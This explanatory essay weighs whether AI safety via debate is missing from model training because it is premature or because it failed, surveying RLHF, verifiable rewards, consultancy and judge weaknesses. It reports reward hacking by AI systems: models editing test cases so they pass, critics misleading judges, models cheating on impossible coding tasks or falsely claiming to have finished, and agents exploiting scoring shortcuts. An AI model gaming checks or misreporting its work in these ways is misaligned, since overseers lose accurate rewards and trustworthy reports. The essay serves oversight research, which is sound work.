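# Is AI safety via debate missing from model training because it is premature or because it failed?

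## What is debate as a way of training AI?

Debate is a proposed method for training AI in which two systems argue before a judge, and the one the judge declares the winner earns the reward. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, introduced it in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Debate is part of scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI systems accurately when they are more capable than their supervisors.

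More than eight years later, no developer of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose systems) has said publicly that it uses debate to train its released models. There are two broad explanations for this. The prematurity view is that the need for debate has not arisen or the method is not ready. The failure view is that debate does not work, or that methods needing fewer resources do the same job as well. Weighing these views requires understanding the problem debate addresses, which begins with how models get their rewards now.

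### Where the reward comes from

A language model is first trained to predict text, and then usually to imitate good example answers. Developers then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, each answer gets a number called a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-reward answers more likely. The main methods differ in what produces the reward.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the standard version, in which the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where r is the reward model's score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). If the scores are equal, A has a 50% chance of being preferred, and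 if A leads by about 1.1 points, it has a 75% chance. Developers then train the language model to give answers that score well, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point.

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces human raters with a language model. In Constitutional AI, which Liu and colleagues give as an influential example, a model writes two answers and an AI evaluator picks the better one. This costs far less than human labour, but any bias in the evaluator directly enters the training signal.

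In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program compares the answer with an answer key or runs the code against a test suite, so no one has to judge it. *Tulu 3* (2024), which introduced the method under that name, describes a fixed positive reward for an answer that passes the check and zero for one that does not. This suits mathematics and programming, but not fuzzy tasks, meaning those whose results no automatic check can mark right or wrong, such as writing well or designing an experiment.

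In all these methods, the reward is only as good as the judge or check behind it. Reward hacking is when a model earns a high reward by exploiting errors in how developers compute it, without doing the task well. This takes no ill intent, since training pushes the model towards whatever scores highly, including answers that score highly by mistake. For the same reason, as Liu and colleagues explain, a reward model can be accurate on average and still be a bad target for optimisation. Optimisation leads the model to the answers that the reward model overrates by a large margin.

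The hacks differ depending on the source of the reward. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) mentions coding models that edit test cases so that the tests always pass. Exploits are harder to identify when the grader is an AI, and *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists sycophancy, self-praise and length among them. With human raters, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) points out that if the raters cannot tell true answers from false ones, RLHF trains a model to sound truthful, whether or not it is.

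### The game proposed in 2018

Irving and colleagues began by ranking tasks by how hard they are for people. People can do some tasks themselves, so a model can learn those by imitation. Other tasks, such as making a simulated robot do a backflip, are too hard for people to do but easy enough to recognise when done, so human ratings suffice. For the hardest tasks, a person can't tell whether even a fully explained answer is correct, because a flaw may be too subtle to notice. A second system could point out the flaw, but its claim may be wrong, so someone has to answer it, and that answer may have flaws too. In debate, this exchange continues until it reaches something the judge can settle.

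They aimed at tasks too hard for people to judge directly because they expected such tasks to make up more and more of the work of capable systems. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* gives a current example, an AI agent that completes a whole research project in quantitative social science. Evaluating the output takes human judgment, but even an expert would find it very difficult to judge directly.

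The simplest version of the game goes like this:

1. Both debaters receive a question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads all of it and picks a winner, under an instruction such as choosing whoever said the most useful true thing.
5. The game is zero-sum, so one debater's gain is the other's loss, and each trains to raise its own chance of winning.

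The two debaters can be copies of one model. This arrangement, called self-play, had already produced Go programs far stronger than any human, and it is attractive because the opponent improves as the player does. After training, the model can be deployed without the debate, so it only gives its answer, as in step 2.

Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a question about where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer, and the judge leans his way. Alice replies that Bali is out because the passport won't arrive in time. Bob counters that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If the debate had stopped earlier, the judge might have felt sure and been wrong. The judge also never hears most of what bears on the choice, such as the quality of the beaches or the weather in February. The debate follows a single line of argument, the one the debaters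 think will decide the outcome. If both play well, the fact that Bob could not find a better line is evidence about the lines nobody pursued.

Go is a clearer example. A novice can't tell whether a champion program's move is good. But if a second copy of the program plays the best reply it can find, and the two play to the end, the novice only has to count the score.

Training by debate rests on the 2018 paper's claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If that holds, a debater who opens with a falsehood should expect to lose, and training should push both debaters towards telling the truth as convincingly as they can. More precisely, the hope was that honesty would win in every Nash equilibrium of the game, meaning every pair of strategies from which neither player could gain by changing strategy alone, and that ordinary training methods would get close to one. "AI safety via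 debate" supports the claim with an analogy to complexity theory, in which a debate can settle far harder questions than its judge could check unaided, and with a small experiment on images of handwritten digits. The paper leaves open, as an empirical question, whether the claim is true for human judges and real questions.

*AI safety via debate* (2018) also discusses several ways the method could fail. Judges may cling to what they already believe. If both debaters become honest, they might get out of practice at catching lies and then lose to one that starts lying again. Rewarding a system for being convincing could also train it to deceive, though the paper responds that ordinary reinforcement learning already lets agents fool their reward functions. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), published a few months later, asks whether debate's central claim holds for statements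 that are not easy to fact-check, and whether people can judge debaters who are more persuasive than they are.

Two of the 2018 worries are reasons a company might pass over debate. If debating well takes capacity that a model could otherwise use for answering, debate-trained models will be weaker than their rivals, and Irving and colleagues concluded that developers would then be less likely to use the method. They also worried about competition from training environments that run much faster because they need no human input. They were thinking of simulated worlds, but RLVR has the same advantage.

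### One round, with the reward written out

At Google DeepMind, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on a version of the game in which only one side offers an answer. The proposer gets a mathematics problem and writes a solution. The critic reads the problem and the solution and writes an objection. Both may reason privately first, but the judge, a smaller and weaker language model, sees only the visible text. It then votes on whether the proposer's final answer is correct, eight separate times, because a language model's verdict can vary from one run to the next. If k of the eight votes favour the proposer, the rewards are

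proposer: k/8

critic: 1 − k/8

If the proposer gets six votes, its reward is 0.75 and the critic's is 0.25. The two rewards always add up to 1, so the game is constant-sum. Subtracting one half from each, which gives +0.25 and −0.25, makes it zero-sum without changing what either player should do. (The experiment also deducted reward for overlong objections and badly formatted text.) One model plays both parts under different prompts, training as the proposer on roughly half of each batch and as the critic on the rest. The judge stays frozen throughout.

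To see what the critic adds, suppose the proposer can write either a correct solution or a polished one with a sign error, and the judge alone would accept either with seven of eight votes. Plain RLAIF would then give both a reward of 0.875, so training would not favour the correct one. With a critic, the correct solution still gets six votes because the critic can raise only minor objections, but the flawed one gets two once the critic points out the sign error. The rewards are now 0.75 and 0.25, so training moves the proposer towards solutions that hold up under criticism. The critic also learns to find the errors that most reduce the proposer's reward.

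This example uses invented numbers and assumes that a true objection moves the judge more than a false one, as debate requires. The critic's reward does not depend on being right, so the critic can earn more by misleading the judge when the solution is correct. If false objections could also bring a correct solution down to two votes, the votes would no longer distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones. Winning by exploiting the judge's weaknesses is called judge hacking, and both players have an incentive to learn it.

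In a blog post with the same title as the paper *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare the critic to a highly motivated defence attorney who argues the case regardless of guilt. They do not mind if the critic lies, because developers would keep only the proposer's first answer at deployment. This differs from the 2018 proposal, where Irving and colleagues stressed that nobody has to lie, since both debaters choose what to argue for and may even agree. In the DeepMind version, only the proposer is meant to be honest. Other designs are closer to the original. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), for example, the critic can agree with the proposer, in which case both can win.

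The human role has also changed since the 2018 proposal, in which a person judges the debate, or a model trained to predict that person's verdicts does so when human time is short. Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect an AI from the previous generation to judge, while people write the rules of the debate and audit the results.

### The other thing called debate

Much of the machine-learning literature uses the word "debate" for methods other than AI safety via debate. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023), several copies of a language model each propose an answer to a question, then read one another's reasoning and revise their answers over several rounds. They usually converge on a common answer. There is no judge and no reward for winning. The discussion happens at run time, after training, and does not change the models.

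That technique has had mixed results. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) compared a three-round discussion among three small language models with a majority vote over nine independent answers from the same model, which takes a similar amount of computation. Discussion beat a single model on most of the tasks, but it never clearly beat the vote, and it scored 2.3 percentage points lower on common-sense questions. This is a fair argument against using computing power for discussion, but it has little bearing on training by debate, where the question is whether the argument makes the reward more accurate.

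Many studies of debate use a judge but don't train the debaters, so they don't directly test debate as a training method. They prompt existing models to argue and measure how often the judge gets the answer right. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) did this on a large scale and called it a proxy, because the theory predicts accurate supervision only once the debaters have converged in training. Models that haven't been trained with a reward for winning may argue badly, or may not yet have discovered how to cheat, so these studies could underestimate or overestimate how well debate would work in training.

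### Consultancy, the usual comparison

A judge may do well after a debate only because an expert explained the question. Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy to separate the value of having an opponent from the value of having an expert. In consultancy, the judge chooses between two answers after talking with a single expert, who argues for the correct answer half the time and the wrong one the other half. No opponent replies to the expert. They doubled the consultant's length limits so that the judge gets as much argument per round as in a debate.

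Consultancy was designed as a worst-case variant of RLHF, in which one unreliable expert tries to persuade a rater who cannot check the claims. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that a person deciding whether to accept a single model's answer is already in a situation structured like a consultancy.

The 50/50 rule makes consultancy rather easy to beat, as Kenton and colleagues conceded in 2024. A model in actual training isn't assigned the wrong answer half the time. Fabien Roger's 2024 post *Open consultancy* describes a version in which the model chooses which answer to argue for. Elasky and colleagues prefer this version as a baseline because it has no critic but doesn't force the model to argue for a wrong answer. They also note that if the consultant gives only its answer, without defending it, the method is essentially plain RLAIF. The relevant comparison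 for a company choosing a training method is between the same judge with and without a critic.

*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) argues against scoring these comparisons by judge accuracy. Current models are already fairly truthful, so a judge can be right most of the time without doing any oversight. The paper instead proposes measuring how much more reward a model gets for arguing for the true answer than for the false one, which is closer to what training would act on.

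## What would set a premature method apart from a failed one?

Companies could be leaving debate out of training for at least four reasons. The prematurity view and the failure view cover two each:

- No need yet (prematurity). Answer keys, test suites, human raters and AI graders still catch enough errors in the tasks companies train on, so a critic would add little.
- Not ready (prematurity). Some training tasks already exceed what graders can check, but models argue or judge too poorly for debate to help, or developers can't yet stop the players from cheating.
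- Cheaper rival (failure). Debate makes rewards more accurate, but a method that costs less does so equally well.
- Does not work (failure). Once debaters have trained against a judge, its verdicts are no more accurate than they would be without a critic.

"Working" here means only that debate produces more accurate rewards. In the comments on *Scalable oversight*, a forum post, one critic calls the larger claim that debate could be the basis of a solution to alignment "fairly clearly false". The critic argues that debate does nothing about inner alignment, the problem of whether a model comes to pursue the goal that developers meant to teach it through rewards. A company that only wanted better rewards could accept this argument and still use debate.

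### Who has argued for each explanation

Julian Michael, who led the 2023 experiments that introduced consultancy, gave both prematurity explanations in one talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate* (Michael, 2024). Michael recommended debate for hard tasks "once the models are strong enough for this to matter", which suggests that debate was not needed yet. Michael also said that models weren't very good at judging or debating, and expected debate to need as much investment as RLHF receives before it could compete.

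Geoffrey Irving, the first author of the 2018 proposal, puts more weight on the method not being ready. He told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that people can argue for hours and trade hundreds of points, whereas models lose accuracy after a couple of turns, so "we're not in the right regime yet." The UK government's AI Security Institute, where Irving was then chief scientist, had published *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* a year earlier. According to that paper, the missing pieces also include good human input, guarantees that training explores enough of the possible behaviours, and a solution to obfuscated arguments, in which a false conclusion survives because neither debater can find the flaw.

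A method that is "not ready" could just as easily be classed as failed. If a company tries debate and gives up because the arguments fall apart, debate has failed there. It was premature only if stronger models, better judges or more engineering would plausibly remove the obstacle. Irving recalls that Alec Radford and Paul Christiano tried RLHF on language at OpenAI in 2017 and could not get it to work, though it later became a standard way to train chatbots. Reinforcement learning on long chains of reasoning also took off later than Irving expected, perhaps because models first had to get better at correcting their own mistakes. In both cases, an early trial would have failed, but that failure would have been a poor guide to whether the method would work later.

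Obfuscated arguments are a harder case because the debater hiding a flaw improves along with the one looking for it. Irving says there is still no good solution. If neither stronger models nor new debate rules help, this obstacle belongs under "does not work".

*Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* supports the explanation that debate is missing from training because rival methods need fewer resources. In its toy experiment, judges see only a few patches of a picture. When the judges were trained on the game itself, debate did about as well as consultancy. With untrained judges, the opponent seemed to act "mostly as a regularizer against reward hacking", restraining the first player without revealing much that the judge could use. If restraint is all a critic provides, there may be simpler ways to get it. Elasky and colleagues also found that one critique, with no rebuttals,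 gave most of debate's benefit with fewer resources.

A single critique can be seen as a rival to debate or as a short version of it. Commenting on Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal's post *When does debate help a weak judge* (2026), Michael objected that their setup, in which the critic may agree with the proposer, "just sounds like a scaffolded grader". The distinction depends on how the critic is trained, not on the number of turns. If the critic is trained on a reward for winning, the method is debate, even if the critic speaks only once. If a developer merely prompts an existing model to list errors for the grader, the critique is a substitute for debate, and its success would support the cheaper-rival explanation.

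Marius Hobbhahn made several arguments of principle for "does not work" in *The limits of AI safety via debate*. In one example, someone from the year 1800 has to judge whether a time traveller played the video game Fortnite this morning. The judge knows nothing about electricity or computers, so an opponent could make the truth sound absurd. Rohin Shah, who later worked on Google DeepMind's debate experiments, replied that the judge need not understand everything, only find the claim more plausible than the counterclaim. Shah also argued that refuting a lie is easier than Hobbhahn assumed, because the refuter can keep pointing out flaws in it without first establishing a whole alternative theory. Hobbhahn withdrew most of the objections. Both agreed that whether debate works depends on the 2018 claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

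### What each explanation predicts

All four explanations predict that companies don't use debate today, but they differ on what should happen as conditions change.

| Explanation | As debaters outgrow the judge | In trials on fuzzy tasks | Once companies' graders fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| No need yet | The benefit starts near zero and grows | Debate helps wherever the judge alone misses errors | Companies try debate and keep it |
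| Not ready | Little benefit now, more with better models or judges | Weak results now, better ones with later models | Companies try debate, drop it and come back |
| Cheaper rival | The benefit grows, but no faster than the rival's | Debate beats the judge alone but not the rival | Companies adopt the rival, and it holds up |
| Does not work | The benefit stays flat or turns negative | Debaters learn to persuade, and accuracy does not improve | Companies that try debate abandon it |

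The first column contains Michael and colleagues' 2023 prediction that as experts get better at arguing convincingly for falsehoods, judges should do worse in consultancy and better in debate. This can't hold for every judge, though. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites an earlier idea from Irving and Amanda Askell that judges need some minimum capability before debate helps them at all. A weaker judge might just add noise to the reward.

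If debate is premature, its benefit to the judge should rise and then fall as the debaters become more capable relative to the judge. A judge who can check the answer unaided gains little from a critic. The gain should grow as the debaters' advantage increases, then disappear if the judge can no longer follow them. If debate doesn't work, there should be no such rise. An experiment at either end of the range can't distinguish the two explanations, because both predict a null result there. A more informative experiment would keep the same competent judge and make the debaters stronger in steps.

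Fuzzy tasks, which have no verifiable answer, are a more direct test of debate than mathematics because debate is meant for them. Kenton and colleagues wrote of their 2026 experiment on mathematics that anyone who had correct answers to train on would simply use them. Success in mathematics can therefore show that a critic makes the reward harder to hack, but not that companies need one. The researchers call transfer to fuzzy tasks the most critical open question, and warn that a judge may find it much harder on those tasks to tell sound reasoning from persuasive or flattering arguments.

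Success is hard to measure without an answer key. In the 2024 talk, Michael describes one solution, called sandwiching. A non-expert judges with the help of debate, and researchers compare the verdicts with those of experts who can assess the work themselves. This only works for tasks that experts can still judge, so applying the result to superhuman work requires a further assumption.

The last column needs care because companies have other options when a grader fails. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that models trained against reasoning judges learned to produce adversarial outputs that also scored highly on a popular AI-judged benchmark. Its suggested remedies include training the judge on adversarial examples, updating its prompt or rubric, and combining several judges. Companies would probably try these before debate whichever explanation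 is right. If the remedies keep working as models improve, that would support the cheaper-rival explanation. If they stop working, the prematurity view predicts serious attempts at debate.

Competition could make that prediction unreliable. Irving thinks that the alignment methods that work may cost more than those that don't, and suggests that companies might accept one that runs 2 to 10 times slower only during a coordinated pause in AI development. A company could then pass over debate for a cheaper method that gives worse rewards. That choice would be evidence of competitive pressure, but it wouldn't fit the cheaper-rival explanation, which requires the cheaper method to work as well as debate.

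### How little absence shows

An illustrative calculation with invented numbers shows why the absence of debate from released models is weak evidence. Start at even odds between the two views. Suppose that if debate is premature, there is a 95% chance that no company would have announced using it by now, with the other 5% allowing for an early adopter. If debate has failed, the chance is 98%. Bayes' rule says to multiply the starting odds by the ratio of these probabilities:

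1 × 0.95/0.98 ≈ 0.97

Odds of 0.97 to 1 put the probability that debate is premature at 49%, down from 50%. Eight years without adoption is weak evidence that debate failed, because we would expect the same if it were premature.

Now suppose that researchers successfully train a model by debate with a weak judge, and that this result is five times as likely if debate is premature as if it has failed. The odds that debate is premature become 0.97 × 5 ≈ 4.85, a probability of 4.85/5.85, or about 83%, so this one experiment is stronger evidence than all the years debate has been missing from model training.

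The factor of five assumes that "failed" mostly means "does not work". Someone who favours the cheaper-rival explanation also expects debate to succeed in a trial against a plain grader. To see how much this changes, give each of the four explanations a 25% probability, leave out the tiny effect of absence, and again invent the chances of a successful trial:

| Explanation | Probability before | Chance of a successful trial | Probability after |
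|---|---|---|---|
| No need yet | 25% | 50% | 40% |
| Not ready | 25% | 20% | 16% |
| Cheaper rival | 25% | 50% | 40% |
| Does not work | 25% | 5% | 4% |

The success nearly rules out "does not work", but the combined probability of the explanations that call debate premature reaches only 56%. "No need yet" and "cheaper rival" remain equally likely because debate works under both. Telling them apart requires a trial that compares debate with the best such rival on tasks where the plain grader fails.

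### Can "not needed yet" excuse every null result?

A defender of debate can explain away almost any disappointing experiment. If the judge did well without the debate, they can say the task was too easy, and if the judge was lost, they can say the task was too hard or the judge too weak. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* acknowledges that ordinary RLHF may solve a simple task quite well, while training on a very complex one might never start to work. No result can count against debate unless someone says in advance which tasks are hard enough to need it but easy enough for it to work.

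The null result in a small study by Guan and Hou (2026), *When Debate Fails*, can support either view. They trained models on a version of debate in which one player breaks a claim into parts and the other estimates how likely each part is to be true. Training produced no clear improvement. They describe the failures as "structural rather than artifacts of scale", but they also say that the results don't refute the framework and list the small size of their models as a limitation. The player making the claims barely changed during training, so the experiment provides little evidence about what skilled debaters would do, though it provides some evidence that this game is hard to learn.

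The excuse is fair in that case because researchers can check whether a player learned anything without knowing whether debate helped the judge. Other excuses should meet the same standard. Before the trial, researchers can measure how often the judge errs alone, and whether the critic recognises wrong answers better than the judge does. Elasky and colleagues propose a similar audit, which also covers whether the judge checks the critic's claims or merely summarises them. Their evidence for it comes from a handful of model pairings, so any threshold is tentative. Testing the judge's behaviour also comes close to testing whether debate will help, so researchers should set the pass mark before anyone sees the result. If an experiment meets conditions like these and debate still adds nothing, its defenders have to count that as a failure.

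There should also be a limit to blaming null results on the type of judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) suggests that some null results reflect poor AI judges, but human judges would be too slow and expensive for most of a large training run. If AI judges capable of following the arguments still gained nothing from debate across several generations of models, debate would have failed as a general training method, even if it helped human judges.

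The prematurity view would be wrong if that happened on fuzzy tasks where the judge alone makes many mistakes and the debaters have demonstrably learned to argue. It would also be wrong if one cheaper method kept matching debate as the debaters grew stronger. It would be seriously weakened if companies invested in debate on the scale of RLHF after their graders failed, and then got better rewards from something else.

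Proponents of the failure view should also state what would refute it, because a sceptic could otherwise dismiss any success as a toy or suppose that some unnamed cheaper method would have done as well. Repeated training successes with judges weaker than the debaters would refute the claim that debate "does not work", provided that those successes held up under long training. Michael and colleagues warned that their judges may have done well partly because the dishonest debaters missed a winning strategy, and *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) raises a similar worry about stronger models. To refute the failure view as a whole, debate would also have to beat the best cheaper method on fuzzy tasks, with the same computing budget, and keep its lead as the debaters improved.

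## Do today's training tasks exceed what judges can check?

The "no need yet" explanation assumes that companies' existing graders can tell good work from bad on training tasks. Whether that is true depends on the task, and tasks fall roughly into three classes.

People can check some training tasks that no program can. For example, a competent person can tell a good summary of a short article from a bad one. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) put most writing in this class. They think models write well because companies trained them on similar tasks with human feedback or AI critique, which is reliable enough for those tasks.

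Software can check the answers to other tasks. Few people could say whether a long proof or a large program is correct, but it can be run through a proof checker or a test suite.

The rest are hard to supervise, and debate was meant for tasks like these. Bowkis and colleagues define them as "tasks without clear evaluation criteria, for which human judgement is systematically flawed." Examples include choosing a research direction, deciding from a week of an agent's logs whether it worked honestly, and judging whether an experiment shows that a model is safe.

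Tasks can move between classes. A better checker makes more tasks machine-checkable, and a more capable model can make a person-checkable task hard to supervise because the model's work becomes harder to follow.

### Past human level with a proof checker

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeros of a function that encodes the prime numbers. According to Maier's *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the release contained only source code for Lean, a program that checks proofs written in a formal language, and no paper. The code is 17 million lines long. A prose version exists, but the Chinese news site 科学网 reports in *“AI攻克黎曼猜想”获Lean数学社区认证* (2026) that it is over 250,000 pages long and that Alpöge did not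 release it. A referee who read 20 pages every working day would need about 50 years to read it.

Checking the code took about a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified the proof after confirming four things:

1. The formal statement of the hypothesis is the right one. It comes from Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where experts had already vetted it.
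2. The code compiles without errors.
3. The theorem that the code proves is exactly that statement. Two independent tools compared them.
4. Every step of the proof is valid. Several independent checkers accepted it, including two that come with their own proof that they cannot accept a false one.

One of these checkers needed only 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 processor threads, and another about 28 minutes on 80, as Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, recorded. What people still had to read was very short. In ordinary notation, the statement is that for every complex number s,

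if ζ(s) = 0, s ≠ 1, and s is not one of −2, −4, −6, …, then the real part of s is 1/2.

Formal proof checking makes an excellent reward. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively at the level of the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. The check is as accurate for a proof nobody understands as for a school exercise, so RLVR can keep improving a model long after its proofs become too hard for people to follow. This training creates no need for debate, because flawed proofs already get zero reward and a critic would make the reward almost no more accurate.

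Companies don't publish how much each kind of reward contributed to their models. Irving told 80,000 Hours that he believes companies have combined verifiable rewards with a model's critique of its own results since o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. He didn't work at any of these companies during that period and isn't certain.

The proof checker verifies only the theorem stated in the code, which may not be the one people wanted proved. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, notes that OpenAI has since retracted three of the papers without Lean code because of a sign error. The post also counts around 38 of 290 theorems, or 13%, whose Lean code does not state the paper's main result, according to a passage quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the social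 network Mathstodon. One paper claims to prove a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary from partway through. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved more. Still, a model rewarded whenever Lean accepts its code could learn to prove something easier than what was asked. Developers can prevent that by supplying the statement themselves, which people can still do.

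Mathematics has also become easier to check by machine over the past year. In February 2026, OpenAI's model attempted ten research problems in ordinary prose, and OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) warned that the proofs were hard to verify without expert review. By September, AI could also write proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) remarked that Anthropic had just formalised the whole of Fermat's Last Theorem "and hardly caused a stir." The same post mentions a mathematician who held back a result because Lean had not yet verified it.

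Developers can use formal proof instead of debate to check whether a model's mathematics is correct, although in 2018 someone might reasonably have expected superhuman mathematics to be one of the first areas where companies would need debate. Debate becomes relevant to checking correctness only if a developer has a model judge prose solutions instead of using a formal checker, as Google DeepMind did to study reward hacking. It could also matter for tasks that Lean can't check, such as explaining a proof well or deciding which theorems are worth proving.

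### When the experts' answers are wrong

Most machine checks are less reliable than a proof checker because they compare a model's answer with one that a person worked out. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) shows how unreliable that comparison can be.

Chandra and colleagues collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists across theoretical physics. Most apply a known technique to a new case, and a typical one would take a world expert about a day or less without AI. One problem is to repeat, in four dimensions, a black hole calculation that researchers had published for five. One of those researchers took about a day to solve it, and Chandra and colleagues estimate that the few other experts able to do it would have needed several days. Two of the weaker models failed by using the five-dimensional formulas unchanged.

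Each problem asks for a number, or a short sequence of numbers, that is hard to guess. Physicists often write answers as formulas, which can take many equivalent forms. The team considered having a language model judge whether two formulas matched, but decided against it because the model would have been an extra source of error.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems with web search, at an average cost of about $2.33 each, and 46 without it. Each model attempted the full set only once, so a repeat might give slightly different scores. Less than two years earlier, *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)* (Chung, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reported that models could not solve most of its research-level problems. The two sets differ, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but the change is large.

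Astra's score was lower at first because the graders marked it wrong on several more problems. When they went back to the experts who had supplied those problems, the experts found subtle errors in their own solutions. After the experts corrected these errors, Astra's answers to all of those problems turned out to be right.

If these had been training problems, RLVR would have reliably compared each answer with a wrong answer key, penalising correct answers and rewarding any model that repeated the experts' mistakes. The errors were found because a strong model disagreed with the key and someone checked again, so nobody would have had a reason to check problems where the model and the expert had made the same mistake.

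This is only partial evidence that the work exceeds what judges can check, since the experts could see their errors once they knew where to look. But it suggests that on some problems, experts now judge less reliably alone than after hearing an objection. Debate should help with such problems, though TheoPhysEval didn't test this.

The benchmark also leaves out the parts of physics that are hardest to grade. Chandra and colleagues write that a concrete calculation with a verifiable answer appears only late in a research project, after someone has chosen a question worth asking. In their experience, current agents lack "taste" in problems and, when asked for new ones, dwell on details that people find uninteresting. Agents are also bad at finding an easier but equally interesting problem when the original proves too hard. The team stresses that it couldn't quantify these impressions, which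 come from its own work and conversations.

If training with checkable rewards explains much of the recent progress, we'd expect models to be very good at calculation and noticeably worse at choosing what to calculate. That pattern fits the view that debate is premature, because it suggests that a better reward for research judgement would be valuable. But it would also appear if judgement takes longer to learn. Irving expects abilities that are harder to check to lag behind the checkable ones, but not by years.

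### Research that people cannot grade reliably

Reviewing research is harder than checking a calculation because the flaw could be in the data, the code, the choice of comparison or the conclusion. Auditing Sabotage Bench, a 2026 test, measures how well auditors find flaws deliberately planted in machine-learning research, and people often miss them. Planted flaws may be harder to find than honest mistakes, since whoever plants them wants them to go unnoticed. But training a model to win a reviewer's approval can also produce flaws that are hard to notice, even if nobody intends it.

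Suppose an agent writes 100 research reports, of which 70 are sound, 20 have flaws that reviewers catch, and 10 have flaws that reviewers miss. (These numbers are invented.) Reviewers approve 80 reports, and 10 of those 80, or 12.5%, are flawed. Now train the agent on approval until reviewers reject nothing. Suppose that half of the 20 rejected reports become sound and the other half now have flaws that reviewers miss:

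| | Sound | Flaw caught | Flaw missed | Flawed share of approved reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70 | 20 | 10 | 12.5% |
| After training | 80 | 0 | 20 | 20% |

The agent has improved, but a report that passes review is now less trustworthy than before. The reviewers can't tell, because all they see is that they no longer reject reports.

Bowkis and colleagues call this optimisation pressure, and it is one of their main reasons for thinking people will struggle to supervise AI agents doing alignment research. Agents may also make mistakes that reviewers aren't used to looking for, because no human researcher would make them. They could produce too much work for anyone to review carefully, or rely on arguments that people can't follow.

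Alignment research is especially hard to check because nobody can directly measure whether a powerful model is safe. Developers can't put the model in a position to do serious harm and see what happens, so they rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and someone has to judge how much these reveal. In most sciences, researchers eventually discover a bad judgement through later experiments. Physicists believed for decades that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, until experiments and a better theory corrected them. But developers who wrongly judge a model safe could release it before anyone finds the error.

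Combining the evidence is difficult too, because the overall assessment can be badly wrong even if each paper is correct. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each suggesting that a new model is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective). We can illustrate the problem with invented numbers, starting at even odds and having each paper, taken alone, double the odds that the model is not scheming. If the papers are independent, the odds become 2¹⁰ = 1,024 to 1, leaving about a 0.1% chance that it is scheming. If all ten rest on one shared assumption and together provide no more evidence than a single paper, the odds are only 2 to 1, leaving a 33% chance.

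This is mostly an argument about where automated research is heading. One of the paper's four authors, Irving, helped invent debate. The paper also cites some evidence from current models. On impossible coding tasks, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. The authors acknowledge that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch, but they worry about the harder tasks to come. They don't assume that debate is the answer, and they doubt that existing versions can handle correlated evidence.

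### How researchers avoid the problem

So far, researchers at Anthropic have mostly automated the parts of alignment research that they can score. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine Claude agents the problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. They chose it partly because, "unlike most of today's alignment research", it has a measurable outcome, the performance gap recovered:

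(trained model's score − weak supervisor's score) / (score with correct labels − weak supervisor's score)

A result of 0 means the strong model did no better than its weak supervisor, and 1 means it did as well as if it had trained on correct labels. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, after a combined 800 hours of work that cost about $18,000.

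The agents also found shortcuts. On a set of math problems, they noticed that the most common answer was often correct, which let them score well without solving the problem the researchers cared about. When the team tried one of the agents' best ideas on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. The researchers suspect they applied the idea poorly. Either way, a high score on the small version did not show that the method would work on a production model.

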